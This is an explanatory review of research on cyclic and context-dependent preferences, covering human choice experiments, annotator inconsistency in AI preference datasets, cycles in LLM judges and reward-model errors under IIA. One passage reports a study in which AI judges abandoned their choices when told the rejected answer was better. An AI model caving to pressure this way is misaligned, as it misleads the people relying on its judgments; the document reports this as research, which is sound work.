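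The model would fail for someone who drew a new ranking for every question. If the first advisor moved between buildings that often, her answers to a repeated question would differ 44 percent of the time. A researcher using the model would estimate an error rate of one third and wrongly conclude that she had a single cyclic preference pattern and often made errors. Birnbaum cites simulations in which the test still gave the right result when preferences changed within sessions, but it can't distinguish the two explanations in this extreme case because they predict exactly the same answers.

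However, there is good evidence against the independence assumption behind the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used. In his 2021 experiment, Birnbaum had 22 people answer each question twice in each of 30 sessions. For 21 of them, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart, and for 15 the trend was significant. This is what one would expect if preferences drift slowly.

Birnbaum took his gambles from the 2018 experiment by Butler and Pogrebna, who had 100 people answer 33 questions twice. The questions came from 11 sets of three gambles. In each set, the gambles beat one another in a circle, like the portfolios in the previous section. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5, with each of the three prizes equally likely. Someone who always picked the gamble more likely to pay more would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

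When Birnbaum applied the true-and-error model in 2020, he estimated that 11 percent of true preference patterns followed the likelier-winner cycle and about 18 percent followed the opposite cycle. The evidence for cycles was significant in four of the 11 sets. In the experiment with 22 people, seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the study.

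### A model in which cycles are expected

Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether transitive preferences could explain the choices. Ranyard and his colleagues, in 2020 and again in 2024, also tested how well a model with cycles could explain them. Their model is a simple version of Tversky's additive difference model, in which the preference for the larger prize weakens in a straight line as the gambles get further apart. For the first of Tversky's students, the strength of this preference is

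2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps between the gambles)

It is positive for gambles one or two steps apart and negative for gambles three or four steps apart, which is why the student's choices cycle. The logistic formula used in the Bradley-Terry model converts these strengths into the chance of choosing the larger prize:

| Steps apart | Model (percent) | Student's average (percent) |
|---|---|---|
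| 1 | 82 | 81 |
| 2 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 40 | 43 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |

Two numbers therefore nearly reproduce ten choice rates. A transitive mixture also fits the same student acceptably, but it is far more flexible.

Ranyard and colleagues compared this model, and a similar one with a threshold, against transitive models for each participant in Tversky's experiment and four replications. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another and penalise models flexible enough to fit almost any data. Three of the replications tested everyone who took part, 77 people in all. For 31 of them, or 40 percent, the best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity. These were 4 of 18 people in the data from Regenwetter and colleagues, 11 of 29 in a 2014 experiment by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, and 16 of 30 in a 2010 experiment by Tobias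 Kalenscher and colleagues. With conventional goodness-of-fit tests, the count was 24 instead of 31.

For 12 of the 31, the fitted rates still satisfied the triangle inequality, so a changing ranking could also have produced them. The rates for the other 19, about a quarter of all 77 participants, violated it. That is far more than Regenwetter and colleagues found, though none of the 19 took part in their experiment.

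In the most persuasive result of the 2024 paper, Ranyard and colleagues used a pretest, or a separate set of choices by the same people, to predict who would cycle. The model with cycles had strong support for 20 of the 29 people they expected to cycle, but for only 5 of the 31 they did not. If cycles were accidents of sampling, the researchers couldn't have picked out in advance the people who would produce them.

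### Using response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) also uses how long each choice took as evidence. Psychologists have documented for more than a century that people answer easy questions faster and more consistently than hard ones. When a choice is slow, the person's underlying preference is therefore more likely to be weak, and the choice is more likely to go against it.

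Suppose someone has chosen X over Y in 12 of 20 trials. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues infer that she prefers X only if, for any time limit per trial, she chose X within that limit at least as many times as Y. If most of her eight Y choices were very fast, Y will be ahead at some short time limit, and they draw no conclusion.

The reasoning relies on a model in which the strength of her preference fluctuates around an average. She chooses whichever option she prefers at that moment, and she chooses faster when that preference is stronger. If X is not behind at any deadline, then preferences for X above any given strength are at least as common as preferences for Y above that strength. The average must then favour X or be neutral, and it favours X if X is ahead at some deadline. This holds for any pattern of fluctuations, even one that is asymmetrical or differs between pairs. If the method establishes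 a preference for every pair around a cycle, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call it a revealed transitivity violation.

Two people in Kalenscher's experiment show the difference this makes. Both violated weak stochastic transitivity. The gambles ranged from a 29 percent chance of $500 to a 41 percent chance of $400, in token dollars. One participant's choices formed a cycle of three gambles, with each chosen over the next 55, 80 and 60 percent of the time, but the response times did not establish the third preference. The other chose $400 over $425 65 percent of the time, $425 over $450 90 percent of the time, and $450 over $400 60 percent of the time, and the response times supported all three preferences.

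Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to all 30 people in that experiment and to 60 people in a 2015 experiment by Davis-Stober and others. In the 2015 experiment each person made 960 choices between 20 pairs of gambles, in four conditions.

| Average per person (percent) | 2015 data | 2010 data |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with an established preference | 57 | 77 |
| Possible cycles with every preference established | 21 | 54 |
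| Share of those that violated transitivity | 19 | 14 |

The last row, the main result, is the share of violations among only the possible cycles that the method could settle. Multiplying the last two rows gives the violations found as a share of all possible cycles, which is only about 4 percent in the 2015 data and 7 percent in the 2010 data. The true figures could be higher, since the method leaves most of the possible cycles in the 2015 data and nearly half of those in the 2010 data undecided. In the 2010 data, the share of settled cycles that violated transitivity varied widely between people, from zero to 50 percent, with a median of 9 percent.

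Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model of transitive preferences and noise can explain these violations, even if the preferences change. Their claim depends on response times tracking strength of preference in the way the model assumes. In the example of the advisor with three classrooms, suppose that each day she ranks the three places in equal steps. She chooses A over B on two days, by one step each time, and B over A on the third, by two steps. If larger differences make her faster, her B choices will be the fast ones, and the method will correctly show no preference for A. But if she answers equally quickly every day, her A choices will outnumber her B choices at every deadline. The same will be true of B against C and C against A, so the method will show a cycle even though her preferences were transitive every day.

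Fast mistakes cause a similar problem. Someone might be drawn at once to the bigger prize and correct herself only when she takes time to think. Her quick answers would then count as her preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues respond to a related worry, that participants weren't paying attention. They point out that inattention usually makes people slower, but this doesn't apply to impulsive answers, which are fast.

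The theorem also applies to a person's true choice rates and response times, but the experiments provide only a sample of these. In the second participant's cycle, the preference for $450 over $400 rests on about 12 answers against 8, a split that would often occur in 20 coin flips. The method therefore provides strong evidence against slow slips as an explanation, but weaker evidence against other explanations.

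### How common cycles are

A minority of people probably do have cyclic preferences among gambles designed to produce cycles. Birnbaum found cycles in 7 of 22 participants, at least part of the time. Ranyard and colleagues found that a model with cycles best described 40 percent of unselected participants, or about a quarter counting only those whose fitted rates also broke the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues found cycles in one person in 18. Regenwetter's figure is probably too low, because the test misses many people who cycle, and the 40 percent is probably too high, because it includes people whose rankings may only have changed.

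None of these figures measures how often people choose in cycles in general. In Tversky's gambles, the prize falls as the chance of winning rises, in small, equal steps. Butler and Pogrebna built theirs so that each gamble in a set is more likely than not to pay more than the next, and the last more than the first. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the most frequent violations in their data also came from small steps. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance to get the money back. These trade-offs don't arise when options differ in only one respect or when one is plainly better.

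Finding even these cycles took many answers. The true-and-error model requires each person to answer every question twice in the same session, and Birnbaum used 30 sessions to study people individually. The other methods used at least ten answers per pair from the same person, usually 20 or more.

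## How much inconsistency has been measured in AI preference data

A developer who collects one label for each pair of outputs cannot tell whether the annotators were consistent. Testing whether an annotator contradicts herself requires showing her the same item twice, measuring disagreement requires several annotators to judge the same item, and finding cycles requires one annotator to judge all three pairs among three answers. These measurements can give very different results for the same people. Two annotators can disagree on every pair without either contradicting herself, and the flat-hunter chose in a cycle without ever contradicting herself.

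### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether annotators contradicted themselves in two datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful prompts are. The researchers used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent.

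Both figures include differences that a perfectly consistent person might show. The annotator had rated the same answer twice in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs. In nearly all the others, she had rated two different answers to the same prompt, and one may have been better. In a wider count in the paper's appendix, the PRISM rate is 55 percent of about 44,000 pairs, and it is almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones. The rates could be this close if annotators scored at random, but also if they scored different answers on their merits.

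The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts. In four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. They considered the other three pairs equivalent, yet an annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of these comparisons and by more than 30 in 17 percent. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 5 percent of comparisons between two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, and in 24 percent of comparisons between two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One annotator scored the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the annotators may have disagreed, since on average they rated one reactor request 15 points more harmful than the other.

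Identical items avoid this problem. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same model's identical answer to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One annotator scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mainly because they could think of no reason for anyone to have a preference about such an answer. The cases are good evidence that some annotators contradict themselves badly, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps.

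An annotator's scores may change without changing which answers she prefers. If she scores every answer 20 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday, all her repeated scores count as inconsistent, although she ranks the answers in the same order on both days.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, but they measured inconsistency differently. For each annotator, they took the prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and compared the spread of her scores on them with the spread in random sets of her scores. They treated a wide spread as a sign of inconsistency. But an annotator who scores a question about school record-keeping at 10 and a request for help with stalking at 90 has a wide spread because she can tell them apart. Someone who scores every privacy prompt at 90 has no spread. The filter may therefore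 remove careful annotators along with erratic ones.

The researchers simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators and calling a prompt harmful if at least three scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The more consistent half also gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Harm verdicts clearly depend on who votes, but this doesn't establish that nearly a fifth of them depend on annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering annotators by consistency improves a reward model.

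Measuring inconsistency directly would be cheap. By their estimate, repeating 5 percent of the items in a job of 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they preferred. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. People noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time, and often gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they had not made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

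*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to chatbot answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer on its own, and the worker was asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. In 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91 percent, the worker's explanation did not mention that the wrong answer had appeared. Of the 50 workers, 39 missed all four swaps.

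Someone can fail to notice a swap and still have a preference. A traveller choosing between two similar hotels might overlook a confirmation for the wrong one, but still pick her original choice if asked again. To notice the swap, she has to remember details of what she chose, and to report it, she has to be willing to say that the screen is wrong. Nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

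The explanations also suggest that many participants remembered their real choice. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the explanation fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, and in 42 it fitted the answer on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague to match either. Wu leaves it to future work to test whether the preferences were stable.

A later experiment by Johansson's group, which Wu cites, provides better evidence for constructed preferences. After people had accepted a swapped face as their own choice, the swap influenced which faces they chose later. Wu's 42 explanations also show that people can give a specific reason for preferring an answer they have just rejected, so asking annotators for their reasons may not be a reliable way to diagnose cycles.

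Wu tested how much unreliable labels matter by training two small reward models on HH-RLHF with some of the labels reversed. When 10 percent were reversed at random, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16 percent reversed labels in the smaller model and 33 percent in the larger. This is expected because random reversals move every choice rate towards 50 percent without changing which answer is chosen more often.

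Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage. Annotators probably contradict themselves most on close pairs, but one who guessed on all of them would reverse only about half, so the experiment exaggerates the harm.

### Annotators who disagree with each other

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four annotators chose the better answer or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. After the researchers excluded pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

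Those rates alone don't rule out simple mistakes. Suppose one answer is clearly better and each annotator picks the wrong one 10 percent of the time. Four annotators will then disagree on 34 percent of pairs, and three on 27 percent. Mistakes are a less likely explanation when annotators strongly prefer opposite answers, which happened in 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

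Three of the researchers read 50 of the disputed pairs from each dataset to find the causes. They could assign more than one cause to a pair.

| Cause of disagreement (percent of disputed pairs) | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |
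| Two different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people want rather than from annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. When two answers differ in length, an annotator who consistently prefers short answers and one who guesses could give the pair the same label.

The usual training methods largely hide these disputes. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, and still by 1.34 points where they were strongly divided. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer better identified the divisive pairs. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who used it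 would have seen more agreement than the annotators showed.

Ghafouri and colleagues have since argued that annotators sometimes disagree because they interpret the instructions differently, not because their values or tastes differ. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. Clearer instructions might remove this kind of disagreement, so training a separate reward model for each annotator would be the wrong remedy.

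### Cycles in people's labels

These human datasets can't be used to measure how often an individual annotator's judgments form a cycle, because none of them could contain such a cycle. MultiPref has only two answers per prompt. In HelpSteer2, PRISM and PluriHarms, people gave scores, which always form a ranking. Wu's participants judged separate pairs drawn at random.

Agreement between people does put a rough limit on how many cycles slips could cause. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators on about 63 percent of labels. Suppose that both groups slip equally often, and at the same rate on every pair. If they all shared one ranking, slips would cause all of the disagreement, which requires an error rate of about 25 percent. By the formula e(1 − e), each person would then produce cycles in about 18 percent of triples. If differences in taste caused some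 of the disagreement, the error rate and the cycle rate would be lower. This limit doesn't cover cycles that come from a rule like the flat-hunter's, which could occur at any level of agreement.

Researchers built some test sets of "cyclic preferences" from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They created the cycles by switching the criterion from pair to pair. For example, they might label A better than B for following instructions, B better than C for honesty, and C better than A for helpfulness. On any one criterion, the scores still rank all three answers. Such a set can test whether a model is able to learn a cycle, but it is not evidence that cycles occur in real labels.

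### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

AI models now supply many preference labels, and researchers can easily ask them about every pair. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models from 2023 as judges. For each instruction in a varied test set, the judges compared the outputs of three other models, two at a time. The researchers repeated this with four different trios.

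When GPT-4-Turbo compared three models in pairs, its verdicts violated transitivity on 4.0 to 8.5 percent of instructions, depending on the trio, and most often when the models were similarly good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts did so on 20.9 to 22.9 percent, not far below the 25 percent that coin flips would produce. Both judges ran on a setting that makes their answers nearly the same each time, so repeating the questions would remove few of these violations.

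Many of the violations of transitivity came from the order in which the judge saw the two answers. Reversing the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts on more than 96 percent of instructions. The rates above average each verdict over both orders. For GPT-4-Turbo, this averaging produced 17 to 44 percent fewer violations than putting the answers in random order. Some violations remained on instructions where order didn't affect its verdicts. When Xu and colleagues asked the judges to reason step by step first, order mattered less but violations became more common.

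The violations mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the instructions. The win rates from GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of 20 models contained no cycles. But when the researchers ranked the models by win rate against one fixed opponent, as is common, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank regardless of the opponent.

AI judges can also reverse their choices under pressure. Wu had 13 AI models choose between two answers, then told them the one they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median model switched 91 percent of the time.

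Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* whether several rankings inside one model could explain its inconsistent choices. They had seven openly available models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

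Their test uses a stricter condition than weak stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time, it must choose A over C at least 90 percent of the time. A rate of 70 percent would violate this condition without producing a cycle, so the results are not cycle rates. Some of the violations are cycles, though. One model usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

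All seven models violated the condition in all four tasks, even when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed. They conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the choices. But their test assumes that noise affects each item in the same way whatever it is compared with, so it doesn't rule out Birnbaum's explanation of the second advisor's choices, that some pairs are harder to compare.

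The researchers then fitted a mixture of rankings to the choices. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did, and for one model's answers to the runaway-car dilemmas it used the equivalent of almost five rankings. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture needed only one ranking. The models violated the condition in those cases too, so a mixture of rankings can't fully explain the violations. One model also needed nearly five rankings for city populations. That question has a right answer, so those rankings are more likely to reflect different ways of guessing than different values.

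Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, and the fitted mixture used the equivalent of two to three rankings. Because the answers came from a crowd, the rankings could belong to different people who were each consistent.

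## How the other options on offer change a choice

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to choose between two options at a time. Adding a third can change how people choose between the first two, even if hardly anyone picks the third. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, introduces three such effects with a choice between two cars, one economical but poor in quality and the other of better quality but expensive.

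Suppose buyers score cars out of 100 for economy and for quality. Car A gets 60 and 40, car B gets 40 and 60, and half the buyers choose each car. The percentages below are invented to illustrate each effect.

| Third car | Economy, quality | Choose A | Choose B | Choose the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 | 50 | |
| Similar to A | 61, 39 | 26 | 49 | 25 |
| Worse than A | 55, 35 | 58 | 41 | 1 |
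| More extreme than A | 80, 20 | 42 | 30 | 28 |

In the similarity effect, the new car takes nearly all its buyers from A, the car it resembles. In the attraction effect, the new car is a decoy that is worse than A on both attributes but better than B on economy, and it draws buyers to A. In the compromise effect, the new car makes A the middle option, and A loses fewer buyers than B.

All three effects violate IIA, because the odds of A against B are no longer 1 to 1. The attraction effect also violates regularity, the weaker condition that adding an option can't raise another option's chance of being chosen. IIA implies regularity, because under IIA a new option shrinks all the old shares in the same proportion. The compromise effect violates regularity only if the middle option's own share rises, for example if A had gone from 50 percent to 55.

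Letting the other options change a choice isn't always a mistake. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish will pass up the steak when it costs the most, but may order it once the restaurant adds a more expensive lobster. The economist Amartya Sen defended choices of this kind.

### The red bus and the blue bus

To apply the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, researchers use Luce's model, also known as multinomial logit:

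P(x from S) = exp(r(x)) / (sum of exp(r(y)) over every option y in S)

Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, so the model gives the car and the red bus equal scores. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. If she doesn't care about colour, the blue bus must have the same score as the red one, so the model now predicts that she will choose each option a third of the time. The predicted share of trips she drives falls from 50 percent to 33 percent just because the company added a bus in another colour. With nine colours of bus, it would fall to 10 percent.

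She would more plausibly keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the car against the red bus would then change from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. This change wouldn't violate regularity, because no existing option's share would have gone up.

### The first experiments

In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported violations of it among 153 business students. The students chose between two or three options in each of six categories, such as beers, restaurants and lotteries, and every option had two attributes. In one beer question, the options included a $1.80 six-pack with a quality rating of 50 and a $2.60 six-pack rated 70. The decoy for the cheaper beer might also cost $1.80 but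 be rated only 40.

Adding a decoy raised the share of the option it was meant to help in 18 of 24 comparisons. The gain averaged 9.2 percentage points, ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Each decoy was shown to a small group of 33 to 40 students. When 93 students answered again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was smaller, with the option's share at 56 percent with a decoy and 53 percent without. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier choices.

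They also tested whether a decoy works by widening the range of quality on offer. A beer rated 40 widens the range from 20 points to 30, which might make the better beer's 20-point lead look smaller. But a decoy rated 30, which widens the range further, didn't work any better. People may instead count how many times each option beats another on an attribute. Among the cars, A beats B on economy and beats the decoy on both attributes, for three wins. B beats each of the others only on quality, for two.

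Itamar Simonson proposed in 1989 that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option they have the best reasons for. This would explain the attraction effect, since a car that beats another outright is easy to defend. He also predicted the compromise effect, since a middle option is easy to defend to someone who cares about either attribute. His experiments supported this prediction, and both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. Annotators who have to write down their reasons may be affected similarly.

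### Where the attraction effect disappears

Later researchers found dozens of attraction effects, but mostly with options described entirely in numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs of hotel rooms or chose between familiar films, and found no attraction effect in any of them. The only statistically significant change was in the opposite direction. Adding "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between two bottled waters reduced the share choosing Volvic, the more similar of the two, from 70 percent to 52. The researchers also failed to reproduce the five earlier attraction effects they knew of that used realistic options.

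In two experiments, some people saw each gamble's chances as numbers, and others saw the same chances as the shaded part of a wheel. The first experiment offered a 73 percent chance of $197 or a 28 percent chance of $516, with a 23 percent chance of $507 as the decoy. The second experiment used smaller prizes.

| Percentage choosing the risky gamble | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, numbers | 14 | 28 |
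| First experiment, wheel | 24 | 26 |
| Second experiment, numbers | 21 | 37 |
| Second experiment, wheel | 34 | 35 |

The decoy had a large effect when people saw numbers and almost none when they saw wheels. Choices were nearly the same in both formats when the decoy was present, but without it, people who saw numbers were much less willing to take the risk. The decoy may therefore have offset a reluctance that the printed percentages created.

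Frederick and colleagues suggest that people make comparisons with numbers that they don't make with pictures. Suppose three cars travel 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, while moving from the second to the third costs $7,000 for just one more. The second car therefore looks like a bargain, but only to someone who has these figures.

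Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also questioned the effect's robustness in 2014. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that it appears only when people can see that the decoy is worse, don't already strongly favour one of the main options, weigh the attributes fairly similarly, and don't find the decoy especially attractive or repellent. These conditions could explain some of the failures, but probably not the result with the wheels. In the second gamble experiment, people rarely chose the decoy in either format, so they could evidently see that it was worse. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett then met all the conditions in a test with films, reported in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (2020), and found an average effect of zero.

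*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) distinguishes visual attributes that people can perceive as magnitudes, such as the volume of a bottle, from those they can't, such as colour. This distinction may explain some of the mixed results, though the shaded part of a wheel is also a magnitude. Layout can also matter. In perceptual experiments, Spektor and colleagues found that the attraction effect reversed when they arranged the options in a triangle.

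There is some evidence of the attraction effect in real purchases. In a large dataset of wine sales in the United Kingdom, shoppers were more likely to buy a wine when the store also stocked a similar but inferior one, although the effect was weaker among frequent shoppers. Devine (2025) argues for testing decoys outside the laboratory, partly because artificial tasks may exaggerate their effect. For now, the effect is dependable when every attribute is a number but unreliable when people have to judge an attribute by looking or tasting. *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* (Rath and Marupudi, 2025) still describes the effect with numerical attributes as the consensus and reports inconsistent results for perceptual options.

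Frederick and colleagues reproduced one earlier attraction effect when each option had both numerical ratings and verbal descriptions, but not when they removed the numbers. Because annotators usually read answers instead of comparing figures, this gives some reason to expect a weak attraction effect among chatbot answers, unless the labelling page shows a score beside each one.

### Models that relax IIA

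Mixed logit assumes that a population contains several types of people, each with their own scores, and averages Luce's formula over them. If half of commuters strongly prefer driving and the other half strongly prefer buses but don't care about their colour, the model gives the sensible shares of 50 percent for driving and 25 percent for each of the two bus colours. It can't produce an attraction effect, because adding an option never raises another option's share within any type, and so never raises the average. It can produce the compromise effect in the table, but only if most people who favour the new, extreme car have B, the opposite extreme, as their second choice.

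Elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972, describes how one person might choose. She picks a desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and rejects every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. The two buses share almost every feature, so they usually survive or are eliminated together and then split their half of the trips. But the model also satisfies regularity. A decoy has no desirable feature that the better option lacks, so it always loses, and the model predicts that A and B keep their old shares. This prediction fits the experiments with wheels but not those with numbers.

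In Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model, the weight a person gives each attribute depends on the options on offer. If economy and quality have equal weight, cars A and B both score 100. If a decoy raises the weight on economy by a tenth, A scores 106 and B scores 104. The model can therefore violate regularity. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander point out in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) that Tversky and Simonson gave no procedure for learning from choices how each set of options changes the weights, so a researcher has to work this out by hand.

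Seshadri and colleagues propose a model that learns such effects directly. Each option's score depends on which other options are present:

P(x from S) = exp(U(x,S)) / (sum of exp(U(y,S)) over every option y in S)

U(x,S) = sum of u(x,z) over every other option z in S

Here u(x,z) is the amount that the presence of z adds to x's score, and it can be negative. For the commuter, we can set u to −0.69 for each bus when the other is present, and to zero for every other pair. With all three options available, the car's score is 0 and each bus's score is −0.69. Since exp(−0.69) is about one half, the car's share is 50 percent and each bus's share is 25 percent. The model can also produce an attraction effect. If a decoy adds 0.35 to A's score and nothing to B's, the odds of choosing A over B rise from even to about 1.4 to 1, as in the table of cars.

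This flexibility requires many more parameters than Luce's model has, but far fewer than an unrestricted model, which gives every option a separate score in every possible set.

| Number of options | Luce's model | Context-dependent model | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | n − 1 | n(n − 1) − 1 | (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 4,097 |
| 100 | 99 | 9,899 | about 6 × 10³¹ |

A version with fewer parameters describes each option by two short lists of r numbers, one for how the other options affect it and one for how it affects them. For n options, that makes 2nr parameters, or 400 for 100 options when r is 2.

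Seshadri and colleagues tested the model on about 8,000 commuting and shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. The data clearly violated IIA, and the model predicted held-out choices better than Luce's model or mixed logit. The violation alone doesn't show that any traveller's preferences depended on the options available, since a mix of people who prefer driving and people who prefer the bus would also violate IIA. The model's better predictions than mixed logit's are stronger evidence that they did, although the difference might be partly due to how the researchers fitted the two models.

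They also proved that the model's parameters can't be recovered from choices made from sets that are all the same size. A choice between x and y depends only on the difference between u(x,y) and u(y,x), so the two values stay unknown however many such choices are observed. A preference dataset that contains only pairs therefore can't show how a third answer would change annotators' choices.

Fitting a separate parameter for every pair of options is also impractical for chatbot answers, because most of them appear only once. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) instead models how the features of the available options change what people value, so it can make predictions about new items. *DeepHalo* (2026) uses a neural network and lets researchers choose whether to model only how single options influence one another or also how larger groups of options jointly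 do so.

### How near-copies mislead a reward model

Developers who show annotators two answers at a time largely avoid the problem with IIA. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when annotators choose the best of several answers. Some products already work this way, for example when a customer-service agent picks from a few replies suggested by a model.

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one type of answer and 40 percent prefer another, and nobody cares about differences within a type. Annotators choose among two answers of the popular type and one of the other. The popular type's supporters split evenly between its two answers, so each gets 30 percent of the choices, while the third answer gets 40 percent. A reward model based on Luce's formula matches these shares by scoring the less popular type higher by ln(4/3), about 0.29. Reinforcement learning then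 trains the language model to produce the type that most people like less. If annotators had seen one answer of each type, the reward model would have scored the popular type higher by about 0.41.

In this setting, the reward model gives a type of answer the lower score whenever that type makes up a larger share of the answers shown than of the answers chosen. Here the popular type made up 67 percent of the answers shown but only 60 percent of those chosen. The popular type is more likely to get the lower score by mistake when the language model tends to produce it. If the model produces it 80 percent of the time and annotators see four answers at once, more than 66 percent of people must prefer the popular type for it to get the higher score.

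Xu and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4, and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators who preferred the informative answers about 70 percent of the time. When they trained a reward model on pairs, it picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test cases. When each training question had one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50 percent, and the model tended to score the short answers higher. The informative answers made up 75 percent of the answers in these questions but were chosen only about 70 percent of the time.

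The experiment used a single main prompt and no human annotators, so it shows how the fault arises, not how common it is. But near-copies are enough to cause the fault, even without a psychological quirk like the attraction effect, and several answers sampled from one model are often near-copies.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers might do better to convert each choice among several answers into pairs, but whether this helps depends on how they do it. If they record the chosen answer as beating each of the others, every 100 choices in the example with three answers would produce 60 wins for the popular type over the other and 80 losses, because each choice of the less popular answer counts as a loss for both answers of the popular type. The reward model would make the same mistake by the same margin. If annotators ranked all three answers instead, each one who preferred the popular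 type would place both answers of that type above the third, which would give 120 wins against 80 losses and the right result.

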